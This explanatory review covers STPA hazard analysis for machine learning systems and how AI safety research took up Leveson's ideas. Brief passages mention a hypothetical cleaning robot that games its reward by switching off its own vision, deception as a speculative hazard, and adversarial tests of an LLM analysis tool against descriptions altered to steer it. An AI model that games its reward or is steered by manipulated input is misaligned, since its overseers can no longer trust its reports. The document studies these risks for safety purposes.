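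Here the guide word "intermittent" leads to the useful constraint that *the software must keep an object's movement history when its class changes*. Analysts can derive it without knowing anything about the network's layers, and engineers can meet it by changing ordinary code. But the guide word alone would not have been enough, because changing labels became so dangerous only when combined with the rule for discarding the history. An analyst also has to know how the rest of the system uses the output, and STPA is good at exposing that kind of interaction.

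Molloy and McDermid concede that several of their guide words overlap and might eventually be merged into "false positive" and "false negative". To the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, they reply that such problems do reach the road, citing examples such as a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. Their worked tables for functions such as lane centring and radar cruise control omit the safety requirements, but they discuss a few in the text, such as rejecting physically impossible readings like a negative distance to the car ahead. They had only begun to try the method on a real machine, a small delivery robot in a university building.

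### Wind tests on a learned drone policy

By April 2026 another team had taken up reinforcement learning again, with less interest in layers and more in tests. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, argue that nobody can isolate the reasons for a single command in a learned policy, because they are spread across the whole network. Analyzing every possible situation and action at once would take far too much computing. They therefore train the policy as a whole but evaluate it in pieces:

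| STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|
| Define losses, hazards and constraints | Unchanged |
| Draw the control structure | Divide the mission into subtasks, mainly by phase |
| Find unsafe control actions | Ask which behaviour in each subtask could lead to a hazard |
| Explain them with loss scenarios | Run each subtask under disturbances and look for conditions that accompany failures |
| Derive requirements | Limit where the policy may operate, or change the reward and the training, then repeat the analysis |

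The disturbances include noisy or delayed sensors, slow motors, fog, wind and moving obstacles. The second row departs most from STPA, because a list of mission phases contains no controllers or feedback paths. Such a list can't reveal a late requirement or a conflict between pilot and software, so an analyst would still need an ordinary control structure to find those.

They tried the method on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its package within 0.5 metres of the target. After 20 million training steps, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They published results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone started on one side of a tree and had to reach a point on the other.

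The drone succeeded every time in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate was 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training.

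The study's results don't support this conclusion. Even in the test with one tree and no wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, which is a hazard under the study's definitions even without a collision. With only 20 flights, all successful, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, and the drone had already started to fail at 4.5 metres per second.

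The trial found a weakness that an average over all conditions could have hidden. It also suggested that the cause was too little wind in training, which developers can correct. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. If the drone coped better after retraining, that would be good evidence that they had found the cause, but they left those results for a later paper. They acknowledge that the method finds correlations between conditions and failures, may miss rare cases, and depends on how well the simulation matches real flight.

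### Opening the network or building safeguards around it

These methods differ in how far inside a model they take the hazard analysis. Like DeepSTPA, *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the model, in this case a motorway driving system. It extends STPA over five stages, from information gathering to deployment, and divides the model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Kou and colleagues wrote that all existing methods treated deep learning models as black boxes, although DeepSTPA had modelled layers two years earlier. Their evidence also has a common weakness, which is that they rated the methods themselves, scoring STPA "moderate" for learning-based systems and UniSTPA "strong".

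Modules, the parts they chose, are still better than layers for this analysis. The system they studied has separate modules with defined interfaces, even though its developers train them together. An engineer can write a requirement for a perception module's output, as for any network that acts as a sensor. Usually nobody can say what a network's fourth layer should output for a pedestrian, so nobody can write a constraint for it. But when modules are trained together, a change meant to improve perception may also alter planning, so engineers have to test both again.

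*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design (2025)* instead places controls around the model, including input and output checks, redundant sensors, and human oversight. A team can use these with a model that it bought and can't retrain. But each safeguard is a new controller with its own unsafe control actions, such as suppressing a correct output. A car that brakes only when a second sensor confirms a pedestrian will make fewer needless stops, but it will also ignore a correct detection whenever the second sensor misses the person.

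Like the monitor for openpilot, an output check works best on visibly wrong data. Without another source of information, it will let a false "path clear" through. To address that error, developers need either an independent sensor or a reason to examine their training data. The training loops are the part of DeepSTPA most likely to provide that reason.

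## Judging whether an analysis is sound and worth its cost

A finished STPA consists of a diagram and a set of tables. Nobody has a list of the system's true hazards to compare it with, and a long table may be thorough or just repetitive. A reviewer can still check whether the parts are consistent with each other and test the analysis against knowledge the analysts did not use.

### Checks for a reviewer

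| Check | Sign that the analysts skipped it |
|---|---|
| Every unsafe control action leads to a listed hazard, and every hazard to a listed loss | A missing or undefined hazard number, or an entry linked to every hazard |
| The analysts tried every control action against all four types | Blank cells, or "N/A" without a reason |
| Every entry states when the action is unsafe | "The system provides a score", with nothing about the patient |
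| Every controller gets feedback about each value in its process model | A controller with arrows going down and none coming up |
| Every scenario reaches something the designers can change | A scenario that ends with "human error" or "the network misclassified the object" |
| Every requirement has a test that the system could fail | Words such as "adequate" or "timely" without a number or a condition |
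| If a part is learned, someone in the diagram controls its training | Nothing above the network except the system it runs in |

For the emergency brake, a reviewer could trace the 18-metre constraint back through the discarded radar echo to UCA-1, H-1 and L-1. Krauss (2015), in *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA*, recommended keeping such links in the requirements. An engineer who later wants to relax the constraint can then see what it is meant to prevent.

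The STPA table in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) shows what the checks can uncover. It covers a collision avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes by itself. The table has 14 rows and six columns, three of which are for different kinds of mistimed action. About half of the 84 cells contain "N/A" with no reason. One of these is the "stopped too soon" cell for the command to apply the brakes, which describes the same problem as UCA-4 (releasing the brakes while the car is still closing on an object). "N/A" may be right if the command is a single pulse, but then the reader needs to know which row covers a premature release.

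The same table rates a missing collision warning as "negligible" because the automatic brakes will prevent the crash. STPA's worst-case rule excludes this reasoning, rightly so here, because the warning and the brakes depend on the same estimate of collision risk. Some rows, such as the object-detection signal, are also feedback rather than commands, so they belong among the causes.

An analysis can pass all these checks and still miss something important. The STPA of Continental's motorway system overlooked motorcycles that ride between lanes, and its tables could have been consistent without them. To find such gaps, a reviewer can hold back some incident reports, let the analysts work from the system description, and then count how many of the incidents their scenarios cover. The fertilizer plant comparison worked this way, though it used only one incident, a fire.

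### Comparisons with fault trees, FMEA and other methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, in which the analyst works backwards from an unwanted event through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Before each two-hour task, the students had two hours of training in the method.

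| Average per task | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of all requirements found) | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Coverage (share of all types of requirement found) | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in effectiveness and the extra time for STPA were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. These results are fairly good evidence that beginners write more software requirements with STPA.

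Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's comparison is weaker evidence that groups using STPA find more of the requirements that matter. "All requirements" here means those that the groups wrote with any of the three methods, not an independent list. The three recall averages add up to exactly 100%, as they would if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had counted a requirement again each time another method produced it. In that case, recall only measures the length of each method's list. Coverage is a better measure, and it reduces STPA's lead over FMEA to seven percentage points. The comparison also rests on only nine group reports, three for each method.

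By these averages, the students wrote about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA in about 23% more time, so they were slightly faster per requirement. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless concluded that the older methods seem more efficient because they take less time. With STPA, the students also used nearly all of the two-hour limit and might have found more requirements without it.

Sulaman and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. One author did the STPA of the collision avoidance system, and another, who did not see the results, did the FMEA. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, and judged the results similar. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA ones, because two STPA entries were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. Eleven hazards appeared only in the STPA and eight only in the FMEA.

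The STPA included braking without need, which the FMEA omitted, but it left out failures in switching between manual and automatic braking. Two of those failures scored 80 out of a possible 125 for risk in the FMEA. STPA should be good at finding them, because they are problems between two controllers of the same brakes. The STPA did give more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. With one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five in research.

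Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared four methods for an automatic emergency brake. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, describes how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to produce an unexpected result. For example, a driver's slightly late reaction and a sensor's slightly late report may each be harmless but may together cause a crash. Sun, Li and Zio evaluated the methods using a theory of why people accept and use a technology. This helps a company choose a method its engineers will adopt, but it can't show which method misses the fewest hazards. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, the comparison found that all four have advantages and disadvantages. Sun, Li and Zio also discuss combining them.

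STPA does better in reviews of methods for autonomous ships. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* reports that STPA met every criterion in a review of 29 methods. The criteria include whether analysts can use a method early in development and whether it covers communication between ship and shore. A team can still produce a poor analysis with a method that meets all the criteria.

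Hardly any of this evidence concerns learned components. The students analyzed conventional control software, and Sulaman and colleagues assumed a simple version of object detection. Sun, Li and Zio studied an emergency brake, which may use learned detection, but they compared the methods on the brake as a whole. Only two of the studies cover systems that certainly have a learned component. One person led both the STPA and the FMEA in the text-to-image study, and DeepSTPA's developers rated their own method.

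### Whether a second analysis gives the same result

If the result depends heavily on who does the analysis, a single STPA is weak evidence that a system is safe. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) partly tested this dependence in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. Participants applied STPA or one of two other systems-based methods on two separate occasions. The researchers compared each person's two sets of results and counted hits, misses and false alarms against a reference set. Participants using STPA identified the most risks, but the method's reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. The three methods did not differ significantly.

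This tests whether people agree with their own earlier results, which should be easier than agreeing with another team. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a similar study by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found no meaningful difference in this kind of reliability between CAST, STAMP's accident analysis method, and two alternatives. The problem is therefore not unique to STAMP. But neither study, nor any of the early studies of learned systems, compared two teams that had each carried out a full STPA of the same system.

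Combining several people's analyses may make the results more valid. Dallat and Salmon examined Net-HARMS, one of the methods in the 2022 study, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' results. Experts also found that some of the "false alarms" might be real risks, so a reference list can be incomplete.

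Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA list has 19 entries after merging those that matched the same STPA hazard. The STPA list contains 11 of these, or 58%. If STPA found the same share of all hazards, its 22 entries would be 58% of a total of about 38. The two lists together contain 30, so both would have missed about eight.

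This calculation assumes that the analysts worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If some hazards are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher than the estimate. If the two methods lead analysts to different kinds of hazard, the true total may be lower. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep looking.

Matching the lists is also difficult, because analysts describe the same hazard in different words or at different levels of detail. "The car brakes late" on one list might correspond to three entries on another. A study of repeatability should therefore have someone match the entries without knowing which analyst wrote them, and should publish the matches.

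### Probabilities, priorities and hours of work

STPA does not produce probabilities, so managers can't use it alone to decide whether a risk is small enough to accept. But STAMP covers causes that have no meaningful failure rate, such as a requirement that an engineer forgot to write. Rising and Leveson write in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* that most accidents with modern launch vehicles resulted from design errors or other factors unrelated to component reliability. A precise probability that leaves out these factors can be badly misleading.

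This reply is good for conventional software but only partial for learned components, because developers can count a learned component's errors under any condition they think to test. The sensible approach is to use STPA to identify the conditions and then measure the error rate in each.

Dependence on analysts is also a problem for STPA's competitors. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites reliance on expert judgement, long lists of deviations and a lack of data on software failure rates as limitations of a HAZOP variant for software models. Although the links between STPA's tables don't improve analysts' judgement, its defenders can reply that the links let a reviewer see where two analysts disagree, for example over whether to include a regulator in the diagram.

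Long lists are harder to defend because STPA, unlike FMEA, has no ranking step. Sulaman and colleagues added their own severity levels to the STPA, but they rated 16 of the 22 hazards catastrophic, which doesn't help much in deciding what to fix first. Likelihood would separate the hazards further if anyone could estimate it. Without such estimates, a team can rank its losses at the start and then look for changes that prevent several unsafe control actions at once. This ranks the remedies, which a team often has to do anyway. For example, a missing feedback path that appears in ten scenarios is usually a better place to begin than a cause that appears in only one.

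The effort required varies greatly. The students needed about two hours for a small system, the text-to-image analyses took 10 to 12 hours each, and Sulaman (2014), in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, called the effort moderate. Kim's slide presentation describes a much larger case, the US missile defence system. After standard hazard analyses, two people spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The three months were well spent if the flaws were serious. However, the presentation is meant to explain why engineers should use STPA, and it doesn't include the number of flaws that could have caused an accident.

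A company can measure the cost and benefit for itself. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a narrow pilot in which the company tracks the resources it spends, counts the new loss scenarios, and considers how severe their losses are. Someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks. The company should write down the scenarios it already knows before the pilot starts, so that it doesn't count familiar problems as new. It should also count how many of the new scenarios led to a design change. Those that didn't may still be useful, but they make a weaker case for funding another analysis.

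### Using language models to reduce the work

Filling in STPA tables is repetitive work with text, so language models are an obvious way to reduce the effort. In their survey, Qi and colleagues describe their own 2023 case study, on an automated vehicle, as the first to investigate how analysts could use a model such as ChatGPT in STPA.

In February 2025, Yining Hong, Christopher Timperley and Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University published a position paper, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, in which they used OpenAI's GPT-4o for a modified STPA. Their example was a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and trail managers, and 145 losses. The model derived 1,159 hazards from these in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and then merged the hazards into 50 with human supervision.

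Some of the results are useful. One hazard is that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have thought of without a systematic analysis. They also planned to monitor the assistant with a dashboard, and the later steps showed that nobody was responsible for checking that the operator looked at it.

Other entries fail the reviewer's checks. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. One unsafe control action states, in effect, that delayed actions can cause inefficiency and frustrate users, without specifying which action or how long a delay is too long. A newer model would probably write better entries, but someone would still have to read them. At one minute each, reading 1,159 hazards takes more than 19 hours, longer than a complete analysis took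 in the text-to-image study. The researchers designed controls for only three of the 50 merged hazards. They acknowledge that the analysis can quickly become unmanageable, and that developers may rely too much on the model or do a more superficial analysis.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with some of the checks built in. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an entry or explain why none applies, so it can't leave a bare "N/A" as in the collision avoidance table. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording, broken links and unverified safety standards. If they find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

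This guarantees a complete table only for the controllers in the diagram. The model draws the diagram and identifies the losses and hazards, and if it leaves out a regulator or data team, the tool creates no slots for them. A person should therefore review the control structure before the model fills in the rest.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool. They looked for hazards such as a report released with unresolved errors, or a system description altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for the software, and wrote another 21 for the analysis. On 20 adversarial test cases, the 21 rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

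Their work on comparing models is relevant to human analysts too, because analyses can look much less repeatable than they are if the comparison depends on wording. An early version of the tool matched entries by their identifiers, and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The tool now ignores common words such as "the", divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts a result above 0.4 as a match. "Driver ignores alarm" and "operator ignores alarm" share two of four words, which gives 0.5, so they match. "Car brakes late" and "vehicle stops too slowly" share none, although they may describe the same problem. Comparing entries by meaning raised the match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points.

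With fixed settings, the tool worked consistently with models from five vendors and listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. This consistency does not show that the analyses are accurate, because models trained on similar texts may all miss the same hazard. If they do, agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

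Language models may be more useful for maintaining an STPA than for writing its first draft. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) links the entries of an STPA to the software they describe. Developers who retrain a network every month can't repeat the whole analysis by hand each time, but they could use such links to find the scenarios and requirements that a change affects.

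A fair test of these tools would start from a system with known hazards and compare the model's list with one by experienced analysts. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, which uses a smoke alarm as its example, proposes measuring how many known hazards the model finds, how many false ones it adds, and how long experts need to verify the results. Verification time determines whether the tool saves money. If a model drafts an analysis in ten minutes but an expert needs 15 hours to check it, a team that could have done the analysis itself in 12 hours has lost time.

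## How far the method reached AI safety research by 2023

While engineers were trying STPA on cars and robots, researchers in the separate field of AI safety were deciding which problems to work on. They study how machine learning systems could cause harm, especially future systems more capable than today's. They could have taken up Leveson's work at three levels: citing it, explaining the method well enough for readers to use it, or carrying out an analysis.

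Six texts written between 2016 and 2022 show how far STAMP and STPA reached into AI safety research. Two are research agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to analyzing existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's future. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's analysis of Codex, a model that writes computer code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which began as a workshop paper in 2020, and the handbook chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argue that AI safety researchers should look beyond the model.

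| Text | Written | What it takes from Leveson |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Nothing: none of the 170 references is to Leveson's work |
| Raji and Dobbe | 2020 | Nothing by name, though the argument is similar |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | September 2021 | One citation, about when safety decisions happen |
| Dobbe | January 2022 | Seven lessons and a short description of STPA |
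| Hendrycks and Mazeika | June 2022 | Three cited works, several concepts and a simplified control structure |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | July 2022 | Two background citations in a hazard analysis of another kind |

None of the six contains an STPA.

### The 2016 agenda and a reply to it

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition is close to Leveson's view because it does not require any part to break. They sort accidents by where the design of the learning system went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, been unable to check the right objective often enough, or trained the system on poor or insufficient data. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase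 because its reward does not cover vases, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

An STPA analyst would recognize these problems as causes identified in the method's fourth step. A reward that doesn't account for the vase is a flaw in the controller's goal, and a robot that learned in an office and now works in a factory may have an incorrect process model. But the categories largely leave out the people around the robot, such as the manager who moves it to the factory or the staff who see it break something and have nobody to tell.

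The agenda does mention safety engineering in its discussion of related work. It lists researchers who study systems that interact with the physical world, and its example is the formal verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, which means proving mathematically that the system behaves as specified. It adds that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. That point is fair, but a reader could easily conclude that safety engineers had little else to offer.

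Raji and Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, compared three of the agenda's five problems with real cases. One is the Uber crash in Tempe, in which the software kept discarding the record of Elaine Herzberg's movement. Raji and Dobbe focused instead on the test driver, who was distracted by a phone. An AI safety researcher might call this "absent supervision" and plan for a supervisor who fails to respond. But Uber already had a safeguard: its managers could review how test drivers behaved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that they rarely did. In STAMP's terms, a feedback path existed but the controller did not use it.

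In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property that AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility. But this property protects people only if someone is ready to intervene. The driver relied too much on the automation, and the car's use of the steering wheel to check for attention was ineffective.

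Another of their cases fits the original agenda better. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. A new drug then proved very effective in a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The weakness was in the data and the learning method, which the 2016 categories cover.

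Raji and Dobbe conclude that the reported causes of such failures are usually "a network of ineffective socio-technical interactions" and hardly ever a technical malfunction. This is close to Leveson's view, but the paper never mentions Leveson, STAMP or STPA, and it gives readers no other method for acting on its conclusion. It ends with three themes for discussion: errors in engineering practice, the use of real cases, and involving more of the people affected.

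A few chosen cases can't show how often organizational problems cause AI accidents. The account of the Uber crash also overstates the findings by calling the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. Dobbe later described the findings more carefully. The NTSB identified the driver's role as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors that resulted from its safety culture. The correction weakens the claim but not the main argument, because a model-centred analysis would have missed all of these factors.

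### One citation, then a set of concepts

The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues cites Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* once, for an estimate that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions occur early in development. The estimate comes from a report for the US Department of Defense, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it to argue that machine learning researchers should not put off safety work.

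Hendrycks and colleagues, however, write that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and that methods for software should likewise not be expected to carry over to machine learning. They cite a book on FMEA for the hardware methods. Leveson had argued in 2004 that software made the older methods inadequate, and developed STPA in response. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same form of argument about machine learning but do not discuss STPA.

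The reasons given are that a trained model's internal numbers can't be interpreted, that the model doesn't divide into separate modules, and that developers can't remove its errors with short patches. These objections are strong against methods that depend on reading code but weaker against STPA, because an analyst can define losses, draw the control structure and list unsafe control actions without knowing how a component calculates its output. They still apply to STPA's fourth step, where analysts of vehicle perception had trouble explaining why a network misses a pedestrian.

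*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeated the argument, citing Hendrycks and colleagues. It adds that software safety engineering relies on a control structure that humans have explicitly programmed. This describes the flow of instructions inside a program, but a control structure in STPA also includes people and organizations that are not programmed, such as development teams, managers and regulators.

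Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their own approach with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and a hazard gets through only if it passes every layer. The model gives a good reason to have more than one defence, but it contains no controllers or feedback, so it can't show that a company's managers are letting several layers weaken at once.

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika took much more from Leveson. They complain that writing on AI safety tends to rely on "inchoate hazard analysis", and offer concepts from established practice to improve it. They explain that safety is a property of the whole system, and that searching for one root cause misses feedback loops and indirect causes. They list factors such as safety culture, the safety team's resources and pressure from competitors, and adapt one of Leveson's control structure diagrams. These ideas are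 the core of STAMP, although the name appears only in the title of a talk they cite, and their main text does not mention STPA.

Other parts of the guide fit less well with Leveson's ideas. One is a measure called "nines of reliability". If an event succeeds with probability p, the number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% gives one nine, and 99.99% gives four. The number of nines, k, measures safety if success means "no catastrophe", and reliability, which Leveson separates from safety, if success means that a component does its task. The two hypothetical pedestrian detectors described earlier were both 99% accurate, or two nines, but only the one whose errors came in a row hit the pedestrian.

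The guide also defines a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, which is broader than Leveson's definition. Its eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" include misspecified objectives, deception and weaponization. In STPA, a misspecified objective would be a cause of a hazard. Weaponization would need rewording as a state of a particular system, such as "a person who wants to build a weapon has access to a model that will help". A company can write a constraint against that state, such as a limit on who may use the model.

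Hendrycks and Mazeika apply their concepts to anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour. They note that an anomaly detector adds a layer of defence, can trigger a fail-safe, and can reduce the false alarms that lead operators to ignore warnings. An STPA of the same detector would begin with who receives the warning and what that person can do. The analyst would then consider an operator who gets the warning but leaves the model running, one who stops it too late, and one who shuts down a model that a hospital is relying on.

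The difference comes partly from the guide's purpose, which was to help researchers judge whether their work reduces existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own tool, the "X-Risk Sheet", is for analyzing a research paper, not a system in use. The guide explains how Leveson thinks about accidents, but not how to carry out an STPA.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

Roel Dobbe, by then at Delft University of Technology, wrote the fullest case for system safety in this period, for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*. The chapter takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and attaches a recommendation to each:

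| Lesson from Leveson | Recommendation for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Reliable components are not enough for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including where the data come from |
| Chains of events can't fully explain complex accidents | Place constraints on people and organizations as well as on software |
| Probabilities are not always the best way to understand risk | Describe what the controller must achieve, do, observe and know |
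| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Keep the expectations of designers, operators and affected people aligned |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, accident investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems without fear |

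Dobbe discusses STPA under the fifth lesson, in a short passage that describes its purpose but not its steps. Elsewhere, the chapter supplies much of what an analyst needs: Leveson's definition of a hazard, advice on where to draw the boundary, and the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. It lacks a worked example that goes from a loss to an unsafe control action and then to a constraint. The term "process model" might also confuse a newcomer, because Dobbe uses it for all four things a controller needs, while Leveson uses it for only one of them, the controller's picture of the process.

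Dobbe comes closest to an analysis when discussing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe checks the system against the four things a controller needs. It could act, because it influenced decisions about families, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguard among its goals. Dobbe argues that accounting for the effects of false accusations would have led to safety constraints, such as a proper way for families to contest a decision.

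The analysis leaves readers to take the next step, which is to identify an unsafe control action such as *the authority demands repayment from a family when its only evidence of fraud is a risk score*. From this, an analyst could derive a rule that officials need independent evidence before they demand money.

Dobbe illustrates the last lesson, on culture, with the Boeing 737 MAX. Dobbe writes that Boeing, under pressure from competitors, gave the aircraft new engines and skipped some checks on how they would affect the autopilot's behaviour. Two of the aircraft later went into dives from which their confused pilots could not recover. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same crashes, which killed 346 people, to show how competition leads companies to take shortcuts.

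Both readings are reasonable, but neither text examines the aircraft's control loop, which would have been a good example for introducing STPA. Flight software pushed the nose down when the aircraft was not about to stall, because a faulty sensor had made the software's process model wrong. An analyst could have listed this as an unsafe control action before the aircraft flew. That kind of analysis is more useful to an AI developer than a general lesson about culture.

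Dobbe also calls large language models unsafe by design because they are complex, flexible and hard to set safety requirements for. The chapter supports this claim with citations rather than a hazard analysis of any particular model, so the claim is a reason to do such an analysis.

Dobbe warns in the conclusion that it would be naive to think the strategies can be applied straightforwardly, because the flexibility of AI makes control structures and process models hard to formulate. Dobbe adds that system safety methods can reinforce existing power relationships, and that vulnerable people should therefore have a say in the design. Analysts can easily neglect this, as they did in the prescription and facial recognition studies, which included no patients or defence lawyers.

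Dobbe later developed PHASE with Rismani and Moon, and it supplies the instructions and examples that the chapter lacks. Dobbe was still making the general argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), on what responsible AI can learn from past disasters, cites many of Leveson's works.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

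Among these texts, only the one by Khlaaf and colleagues reports a hazard analysis of a real and very capable model, Codex. They first tested what Codex could do, because safety engineers normally know a system's abilities before they look for hazards, and nobody fully understood those of a large language model. Codex could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it could not correctly write code in which several processes run at once.

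They then defined four losses, numbered L1 to L4 as in an STPA: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalization; discriminatory harm; and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Direct harm includes violations of human rights and damage to democratic institutions, so the list is at least as broad as the lists in the later studies of prescription scores and facial recognition.

From this point the method differs from STPA. Khlaaf and colleagues compare it to a preliminary System Hazard Analysis, an established technique in which engineers list hazards by source and rank them. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Their published sample has three entries:

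| Hazard | Score before controls | Score after controls |
|---|---|---|
| States or others use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B | 2C |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B | 2C |

A score of 2B is unacceptable and requires stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. At 2C, senior managers decide whether to accept the risk. Scores of 1E and 3E are acceptable after a management review.

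The weapons entry is the least convincing. The controls limit how much people can use Codex and restrict the helper functions it generates. These might make a weapon harder to build, but a finished weapon would be just as deadly, so it is unclear why the severity should fall from catastrophic to major. The initial score also depends on Codex being unable to write large systems. If a better model raised the likelihood from E to C, the same hazard would score 1C, which is unacceptable. Khlaaf and colleagues recognize that this risk may grow as models advance, and call for continuous evaluation.

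The paper cites two works by Leveson, one of them on improving the kind of risk matrix it uses, but names neither STAMP nor STPA. Its analysis has no control structure and no unsafe control actions. As a result, it separates related problems, listing the extra bugs under "alignment" and developers' excessive trust in the model under "system design". The suggested remedies include highlighting generated code and adding delays so that users review it.

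In an STPA, both problems could belong to one unsafe control action, in which the developer accepts a suggestion that contains a security flaw. In one loss scenario, a bug in the existing code leads Codex to write another, and the developer has stopped checking because earlier suggestions were good. Highlighting the code would then help only if it made the developer look more closely. The diagram would also include the managers who decide on 2C risks, and the analyst would ask what they learn about flaws that reach users. In the OpenAI paper, these managers appear only in the table of decision rules.

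The scores have an advantage over STPA because they show a company which hazards to deal with first. The published entries are a simplified sample, so the internal analysis may have covered more of these connections. The paper is good evidence that a leading AI company was using an established safety engineering technique by 2022, though not STPA.

### Where the applied studies appeared

The people who did carry out STPAs of learned systems mostly published for other audiences. Besides the work on vehicles by carmakers, suppliers and universities, the main examples up to 2023 are:

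| Study | Authors' institutions | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception in vehicles (2022) | fortiss, Edge Case Research, Bosch and BMW | SAFECOMP, a safety engineering conference |
| Social and ethical risks of machine learning (2022) | Mainly the Naval Postgraduate School | A workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference |
| Text-to-image systems (2023) | McGill University and Google Research | An AI ethics conference |

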